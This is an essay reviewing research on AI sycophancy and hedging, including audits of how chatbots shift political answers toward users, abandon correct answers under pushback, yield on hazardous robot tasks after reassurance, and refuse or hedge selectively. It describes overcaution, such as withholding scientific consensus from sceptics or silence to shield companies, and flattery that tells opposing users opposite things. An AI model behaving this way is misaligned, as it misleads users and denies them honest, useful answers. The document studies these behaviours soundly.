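If a user asks for a speech against immigration, writing one isn't sycophantic. Chalkidis separated requests for writing from requests for information or the model's own opinion, and found that the model sided with the user much more strongly when writing. For users sceptical of AI, GPT-5.4 mini's average position was 1.74 in writing tasks, compared with 0.56 when they asked for information and 0.68 when they asked for an opinion. A study that tested only essays would mostly measure how well the model follows instructions.

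An answer can also change because the user has made a good point. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four older models (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2, Command R and Mistral) arguments for and against 62 political statements. On a scale from −2 to 2, Mistral's average answer rose from −0.28 to 0.79 after an argument in favour and fell to −0.58 after one against. Kaur sees this as a sign of sycophancy, but the prompt didn't say that the user believed the argument, so the results look at least as much like persuasion. Neither explanation fits Llama as well, because in one version it became more favourable to the statements after reading arguments against them.

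The same problem affects Fu and colleagues' stated opinions, which used evidence from the news item to argue for one side. Their group labels contained no argument about the issue, so persuasion probably doesn't explain the shifts those labels produced. To separate persuasion from telling the user what they want to hear in Kaur's experiment, one could give the model the same argument in every prompt, but say in half of them that the user finds it convincing and in the other half that the user thinks it's wrong. A model that was weighing only the argument should give the same answer in both cases.

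### Standing by an answer

If a question has a correct answer, researchers can also wait until the model gives it and then object without a good reason. This comes closest to the situation of the 1989 volunteers who bolstered positions they had already marked on a scale.

Pushback can make very small models less accurate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer after pushback in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of the cases where they had been right. They corrected only about 13 per cent of their wrong answers. A model that began with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones would therefore lose about 21 right answers and gain 6 or 7. Both rates matter because changing an answer is sometimes right, and a good response to objections should fix more mistakes than it creates.

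Larger models are usually less likely to abandon a claim when challenged. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models with objections such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with a different one in under 2 per cent. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for DeepSeek 7B, a much smaller and older model. The others were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, two Qwen 2.5 models, two Llama models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

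An apology is a poor sign that a model has given in. Alnasser and colleagues found one in a third of the replies, but most of those replies kept the original claim. They didn't limit their analysis to cases where the first answer was correct, so some of the dropped claims may have been wrong.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, did limit theirs. They asked 500 medical questions, kept the conversations in which the model first answered correctly, and then had the user object with a false claim. The models gave in 6.99 per cent of the time on average, which hides large differences between them:

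| Model | Gave in after a correct answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.41% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 2.69% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 14.12% |

GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the answers, including its own, though its judgements on a sample agreed well with those of a doctor and a researcher.

Models were also more likely to give in when the user who objected claimed to be a physician. The odds were 2.62 times as high as for a layperson, which resembles the larger shifts people make toward experts. Deferring to a doctor about medicine is often sensible, but in these conversations the model had already given the right answer, and in about half of them its instructions also contained the verified answer.

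When the user made a false claim after the model had answered, models gave in less often if the user cited several fake sources (5.67 per cent of the time) than if the user offered no evidence (8.69 per cent). When the false claim came in the first message, fake sources instead increased agreement from 1.99 to 3.08 per cent. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered can use its next reply to check the evidence. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning before replying, and they devoted a larger share of it to assessing the user's claim when the claim came second.

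That written reasoning also contains the sharpest contrast with defensive bolstering. The models occasionally spent more than 40 per cent of it re-examining their earlier answer, and then they gave in about 77 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent when they did little re-examining. These models seem to have looked for a mistake in their answer rather than support for it. It's also possible that they were already going to give in and the re-examination was just how they explained it.

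Models gave in almost three times as often when the false claim came after their answer as when it came in the first message (6.99 against 2.53 per cent). Committing to an answer makes people harder to sway, but this result doesn't show that it has the opposite effect on models, because the user in the later case was also openly contradicting the model. Researchers could separate the effects of commitment and contradiction by having the user attack the same correct answer but attribute it to another assistant.

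None of these pushback studies tested the latest models on factual questions. The closest evidence is *SayDo* (2026), which tested whether models controlling a robot would carry out hazardous tasks. In the most realistic setting, Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in 2 of 220 attempts, but gave way in 54 more after the user pushed back. Across all the models, most of those that gave way did so as soon as the user offered reassurance. The GPT models, which included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, didn't give way in any of 1,131 attempts. The models should have kept declining all of these tasks, so we don't know whether the GPT models would hold out as firmly when the user was right.

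## When do AI models hedge or refuse, and is it for the same reasons?

A test that records only which way a model's answers move will miss the conversations where the model takes no side. The model might hedge by listing arguments for both sides, or it might refuse to answer. People also give vague answers, which Bavelas and colleagues traced to situations where every direct answer is unattractive. A chatbot's vague answer can look the same but have a different cause.

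### Counting the answers that take no side

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In most conversations, the user first revealed a randomly assigned view over several messages. A strongly conservative user, for example, called abortion murder and wanted it banned without exceptions. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal and, regardless of the system's reply, pressed twice for a direct answer. In the other conversations, the user asked the question without revealing a view.

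Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each answer took a position. When a system answered that both sides have merit, the judges counted this as a position if the system presented it as its own view, and as a refusal if it attributed every argument to other people. Timoneda's "refusals" therefore include hedging, and we can't tell from the figures how common hedging and outright refusal each were. A user could easily miss the difference between a hedge and a middle position that the system presents as its own.

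The judges agreed on 94 per cent of these labels, and Timoneda left the rest out of the analysis. The main results held with either judge alone, which matters because both judges were also among the systems being tested. The check against human judgement was more limited. Timoneda had coded 700 answers from an earlier GPT model, but the judges scored only 145 of them for their position, and those scores had a correlation of .74 with the human codes. That model never argued for restricting abortion, so nobody has checked the judges on the conservative half of the scale.

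Timoneda sorts the systems into five types by whom they answer and whether the content depends on the user:

- An engager answers most users and moves toward their views.
- A fixed-position system answers most users and tells them all the same thing.
- An abstainer answers almost nobody.
- A selective abstainer answers some kinds of user much more often than others.
- A conditional engager answers few users, but what it tells them depends on their views.

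An average score can make a model look moderate whether it takes no position or gives different users opposing answers. Suppose a study scores answers about abortion from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal) and gives a 5 to every answer that takes no position. A model that never takes a position will average 5. So will a model that gives half its users answers scored 9 and the other half answers scored 1, even though none of its answers is moderate.

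### What the systems did on abortion

| System | Took no position, all users | Took a position with strong conservatives | Took a position with strong liberals | Average position given to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 76% | 90% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 16% | 26% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9% | 31% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 14% | 24% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
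| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 35% | 5% | too few to compare |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | none |

GPT was the only model that engaged. It moved toward users on both sides, but on average it gave strongly conservative users middling rather than conservative answers. Timoneda takes this as unequal treatment by a company that says it wants neutrality. However, GPT averaged 6.79 when it knew nothing about the user, so it moved about 2.0 points toward strong conservatives and 1.6 toward strong liberals. By that measure, it accommodated conservatives slightly more, if anything. The comparison is rough because the 6.79 average includes only answers to the first question, before GPT was pressed.

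Gemma took no position in any of its 900 abortion answers. Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers (35 per cent) to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everybody else. The margin of error on the 35 per cent would be about 8 percentage points either way if the 139 answers were independent. It is somewhat wider because each conversation supplied three similar answers, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

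Claude may have been reacting to how extreme the user was rather than to conservatism itself. It almost never gave moderately conservative users a position. The strongly conservative user wanted an abortion ban with no exceptions, and every time this user summed up that view, Claude argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the mother. When Claude did take a position on the main question, it was sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative. Testing a user with the same politics who accepts an exception for the mother's life would show whether the missing exception made the difference.

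DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok were conditional engagers. Grok accommodated only conservatives, since even strong liberals got answers slightly more restrictive than the middle. Timoneda had predicted that Grok would favour conservatives, because xAI's leaders presented it as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke". Timoneda had also predicted that Grok would engage with contested questions, but on abortion it mostly didn't.

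The averages for these three systems come from very few answers. Mistral, for example, took a position with strong conservatives only about 13 times. The conversations that got an answer may also have differed from those that didn't. Timoneda estimated how much this could distort the gap between strong liberals and strong conservatives, assuming that changing the user's politics either only adds answers or only removes them. Allowing for chance as well, the gap was at least 7.6 points for DeepSeek and 2.8 for Grok, but could be almost zero for Mistral. For Claude, the plausible range included zero, so there is good evidence about whom it answered but not about whether it told different users different things. Without the assumption, only GPT's gap is certain to be above zero.

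### Silence that depends on the question

A system's type on abortion doesn't reliably predict its type on other issues. On Catalan independence, Claude took no position in 96 per cent of its answers, whatever the user's view. DeepSeek became an engager. On a similar scale, it averaged 1.74 with strong supporters of Spanish unity and 9.81 with strong supporters of independence. Grok took a position in 56 per cent of its answers to strong unionists and 5 per cent of its answers to strong supporters of independence, and it leaned unionist with all users.

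Models often took a position when pressed. DeepSeek did so on Catalonia in 19 per cent of its first answers, 95 per cent after being pressed once and 97 per cent after being pressed twice. Grok's rate rose from 9 to 32 to 50 per cent. In these cases the hedge was only a first response, much like George H. W. Bush's long reply about abortion before the interviewer repeated the question.

Some systems had also leaned to one side before anyone asked for their position. In an analysis added after the study was planned, Timoneda had the judges score the replies to users' own statements about abortion. DeepSeek's replies to the user's closing summary averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Even Gemma's replies drifted toward strong liberals, reaching 7.03, before returning to the middle. A user who hears "you make a fair point" three times and then gets a balanced answer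 may not think the model is neutral.

Every system moved toward the user's taste on pizza. Claude averaged 4.5 with users who disliked pineapple and 8.2 with those who loved it, and Grok, DeepSeek and Gemma moved much further. Timoneda concludes that the systems hold back on politics because of a policy, not because they are unable to take sides. The pizza result shows that they can take sides, but not that a developer decided where they should stop. Training can produce a pattern that nobody chose, and Timoneda accepts that the audit can't reveal intent. Mistral also held back on pizza. In answer to the first question, it gave a clear position to only 52 of the 150 users who had talked about their tastes, although the judges disagreed about some of the others.

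Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. Most also gave every user the scientific consensus on climate change, with Grok the main exception. Its answers averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics, against 9.64 when it knew nothing about the user. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

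On climate change, Gemma endorsed the consensus without reservation when users had revealed nothing about themselves, but took a position in only 52 per cent of its answers to strong sceptics and 58 per cent of those to moderate sceptics. On vaccine safety, it took no position in 47 per cent of answers to strong sceptics and in at most 5 per cent of answers to anyone else. The scientific evidence was the same for all these users, so scientific uncertainty can't explain why Gemma withheld a position from sceptics.

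These patterns may not last long. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 also answered rarely, but it gave strong liberals an average of 9.24 and moderate conservatives 1.90. Grok 4.3 gave the same groups 4.41 and 3.58, so it had stopped accommodating liberals. When every answer that took no position was counted as a 5, the overall average was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so a study that used only those averages would have found little change.

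### What happens when raters disagree?

Preference training could produce hedging without anyone asking for it. Suppose half the raters want abortion to be legal and half don't, and they compare a balanced answer with one that argues for legal abortion. If 60 per cent of the raters who agree with the one-sided answer prefer it, and 10 per cent of those who disagree with it do, it wins 35 per cent of the comparisons. In the standard model of raters' choices, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so the balanced answer scores higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If both sides favour their own view to the same degree, an answer against legal abortion also scores about 0.62 below the balanced one.

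Now suppose each side enjoys hearing its own view more and minds the other view less, so the percentages are 90 and 40. The one-sided answer wins 65 per cent of comparisons and scores 0.62 higher. The table shows what training would do to a model that originally gave each of the three answers a third of the time. As before, β is how hard training pushes toward high scores.

| Raters who prefer the one-sided answer | Overall | Balanced answers after training, β = 1 | β = 5 |
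|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of supporters, 10% of opponents | 35% | 48% | 92% |
| 90% of supporters, 40% of opponents | 65% | 21% | 2% |

In the second case, the hard-trained model would argue for legal abortion about half the time and against it the other half. So disagreement among raters doesn't by itself make a model bland. With two equal groups, the balanced answer wins only if the two percentages add up to less than 100, that is, if people dislike the other side's answer more than they like their own side's. The councillor in the free trade illustration avoided taking sides for much the same reason.

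A bland answer can also win when most raters share one view. With the 60 and 10 per cent figures, an answer for legal abortion beats the balanced one only if more than 80 per cent of raters support legal abortion.

The result changes if the conversation reveals which side the user is on and the raters share that user's views. A reward model can then learn a different score for each kind of conversation. With liberal users, raters prefer the liberal answer to the balanced one 60 per cent of the time, so it scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The same raters would therefore train a model to agree with users who have revealed their politics and to give everyone else bland answers.

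Some of the pizza results fit the idea that models hedge because raters are divided. DeepSeek and Gemma usually deflected the first question from users who had revealed nothing, then sided with users who had stated a taste. But the judges disagreed about whether many of those answers were deflections. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, DeepSeek's deflection rate falls from 90 to 18 per cent and Gemma's from 97 to 60. The abortion results fit less well. Gemma took no position even with users who had made their politics obvious, so something besides divided raters must explain its answers.

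The percentages in this example are made up. Researchers could fairly easily get real ones by asking people for their views on abortion, having them choose between balanced and one-sided answers, and reporting the choices separately for each side of the debate.

### Do reward models like vague answers?

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared people's opinions of refusals with the scores reward models gave them. They asked 480 Americans to imagine making requests with innocent or harmful motives, such as asking for classic jokes to put in a book or to turn into insults. The replies ranged from flat refusal to full compliance. One kind, which they call partial compliance, sounded cooperative and never openly declined, but was deliberately general.

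People liked full compliance best, even when they imagined having a harmful motive. Partial compliance was their clear second choice, and it hurt their opinion of the model less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Five reward models and GPT-4o then scored the same kinds of reply. They often scored partial compliance lowest among the replies that didn't fully comply, and several models gave flat refusals their top score when the motive was harmful.

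The participants preferred vague replies to refusals, but the reward models mostly didn't reward vague replies. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models learn to be vague because people like it. One possible reason for the difference is that the raters whose choices trained these reward models were following safety guidelines, and so wanted something different from what a user wants. If so, "learned from approval" can mean learning from people acting as users or from people applying a company's rules.

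The reward models also disagreed with each other. For requests that looked harmful on the surface, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it much lower. So developers who use the same training method could still end up with models that refuse very different requests. These findings are about requests that might cause harm, though, and people may feel differently about a vague answer on abortion, where nobody is trying to stop them from doing anything.

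### Unwelcome answers and awkward positions

Approval could also affect which questions a model tends to avoid. For *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) showed 20 models pairs of questions and had them choose one and answer it. They estimated how each feature of a question affected its chances of being chosen, holding the other features constant. If an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome, the question's rating fell by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would therefore pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14 per cent of the time.

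A high risk of causing harm lowered a question's rating by 120 points, which corresponds to a 33 per cent chance. Harm avoidance was therefore the weaker influence here. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions asking for an ethical judgement.

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy" and suggest that preference training may have led models to flatter covertly instead of openly. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they had no access to the same models before that training. Each model also labelled the questions itself, and the models agreed only moderately about the labels. An ordinary chatbot also can't swap a user's question for a nicer one. To connect this result with hedging, researchers would have to check whether the questions a model avoids when offered two are also the ones it hedges on when offered only one.

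Models can also become evasive when they have been told what to argue. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 616 people in Britain, most of whom had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o about feminism. The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no position. With no assigned position, the model moved people slightly toward "not far enough", which suggests that it already leaned that way.

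| Share of conversations | No assigned position, or "not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, softened wording | 56–66% | 89% |
| Changing the subject to avoid a point | 21–27% | 55% |

Frantzi and colleagues call cautious wording "hedging", but it's milder than answering without a position, since a model can defend a view cautiously. They also found that when the model had to argue "too far", it addressed the reasons given by 92 per cent of people who agreed with that position but only 24 per cent of those who didn't. When it argued "not far enough", it addressed the reasons given by 83 per cent of the people who disagreed.

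GPT-4o became evasive when it had to defend a position it didn't usually favour to somebody who rejected it. Neither the assigned position nor disagreement with the user was enough on its own. Jean Chrétien's supporters were in a similar situation when they had to talk about winning an election under his rival. But Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be scarcer, so the model may also have had fewer good arguments to draw on. They tested only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Repeating the experiment on a topic with equally strong arguments on both sides, such as free trade, would help show how much of the evasiveness came from a shortage of arguments rather than a clash of demands.

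### Rules, harm and uncertainty

Developers also write down how their models should handle politics, and Timoneda describes the two most explicit public statements. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, covers political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic has published a test that scores its own and competing models on political even-handedness and reports how often they refuse. Neither document covers what a model should do once it has inferred a user's politics.

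GPT answers readily, which fits OpenAI's second heading well. It also tells liberals and conservatives different things, but this doesn't obviously break the first heading, because an assistant that agrees with everyone arguably has no agenda of its own. Claude rarely answers, which is compatible with even-handedness, but it answers strong conservatives seven times as often as strong liberals, which isn't. Anthropic's test would probably miss this imbalance, because it asks for opposing positions in pairs of single prompts, without a conversation in which the user reveals who they are.

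Some rules work through filters around a model instead of through its training. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19 per cent of those asked in English. But Timoneda ran Gemma locally, outside Google's products, so its silence on abortion must come from the model itself, not a filter.

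It's still hard to say whether Gemma learned to be silent from rules or from raters' approval. Raters apply the developer's written instructions along with their own judgement, so their choices can reflect both the company's policy and their own tastes. It would help to compare two versions of a model, one trained on the choices of raters who follow the company's rules about political answers and the other on the choices the same raters make freely.

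Harm avoidance explains refusals to help with something dangerous better than it explains silence about abortion. A plain opinion on abortion gives nobody a dangerous ability, but it can embarrass a company if somebody quotes it as the company's position. Timoneda argues that developers weigh this risk against the drawbacks of being unhelpful and of telling users different things. On that account, the silence has more to do with protecting the company from blame than with safety. This would also explain why DeepSeek leaned toward users' views during conversation but mostly took no position when they asked for one, since a direct answer is easiest to quote.

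Sometimes a model should hedge because it doesn't know. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this by giving three models passages about political parties' positions and asking what a party thought. With clear evidence from the 2025 German election, the models scored 97 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy, impartiality and suitable confidence. The score fell to 86 per cent when the evidence was missing, 85 per cent when it was vague and 80 per cent when passages contradicted each other. If hedging mainly tracked real uncertainty, we'd expect the models to do better on these questions, where doubt was most appropriate, and we wouldn't expect Gemma to refuse to answer questions about vaccines when it talks to a sceptic.

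Uncertainty is a more plausible reason for hedging on abortion, because no amount of evidence settles the moral question, and a thoughtful person might decline to pick a side. But DeepSeek and Grok sometimes took extreme positions on abortion with strong conservatives, which they wouldn't have done if they consistently declined to pick a side out of uncertainty.

### Two opposed users in one conversation

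In all these experiments, the model had one user at a time. The closest tests of a model facing opposed people in the same conversation use it as a mediator. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, tested AI mediators in simulated negotiations, such as one between a drug company and a health insurer over the price of a new drug. In the hardest negotiations, a mediator designed to notice social problems increased agreement by 10.7 percentage points, compared with 7.0 points for a generic mediator.

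In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built 40 harder disputes from real conflicts, keeping only those that simulated parties failed to settle on their own in three attempts. The best of eight models closed about a third of the remaining disagreement. This suggests models aren't yet very good at finding a position that both sides will accept, at least when other AI models play the parties.

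A mediator's job is to help others agree, so it can stay neutral without evading anything. A closer match to Green and colleagues' experiment would have a liberal and a conservative both ask the model, in one conversation, whether abortion should be legal. The model would also answer each of them alone, as well as a user who had revealed nothing about themselves. In the shared conversation, a model that had learned to please each user could not agree with both.

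Scoring the answers for integrative complexity would then show whether the model, instead of agreeing, had listed arguments or taken a position that explains when each consideration should take priority. Such a position would be much more useful than a list to two people who have to live under the same law.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Unlike the councillor, a chatbot can tell its audiences different things with little risk that they will find out, because it talks to each user separately. A liberal who hears that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases has no reason to know what a conservative heard. The conversation therefore lacks the pressure from conflicting audiences that pushes people toward compromise or evasion.

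The raters are also absent from the conversation. They made their choices during training, perhaps months earlier, and will never ask the model to explain its answer. What the user reveals can still change that answer, but the process may be more like a habit than like the way Tetlock's volunteers prepared for a conversation. Telling a model that a panel will question it afterwards would test whether the prospect of having to justify an answer has any effect beyond that of information about the user.

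People and models also differ in how much effort evasion takes. Green and colleagues' volunteers would spend time and energy to escape, but refusing takes a model less work than answering carefully, and the user goes without an answer. So, unlike a person's willingness to do extra work, a high refusal rate can't show how strongly a model "wants" to avoid a question.

Developers may resemble the volunteers most, since they do expect to justify their models' answers to customers, journalists and governments that want incompatible things. Unlike any single user, they can also see what the model tells everyone. As long as users can't compare answers, a company risks little by having its model agree with each of them. If audits like Timoneda's become routine, that agreement will be easier to expose, and having the model take no position may start to look safer.
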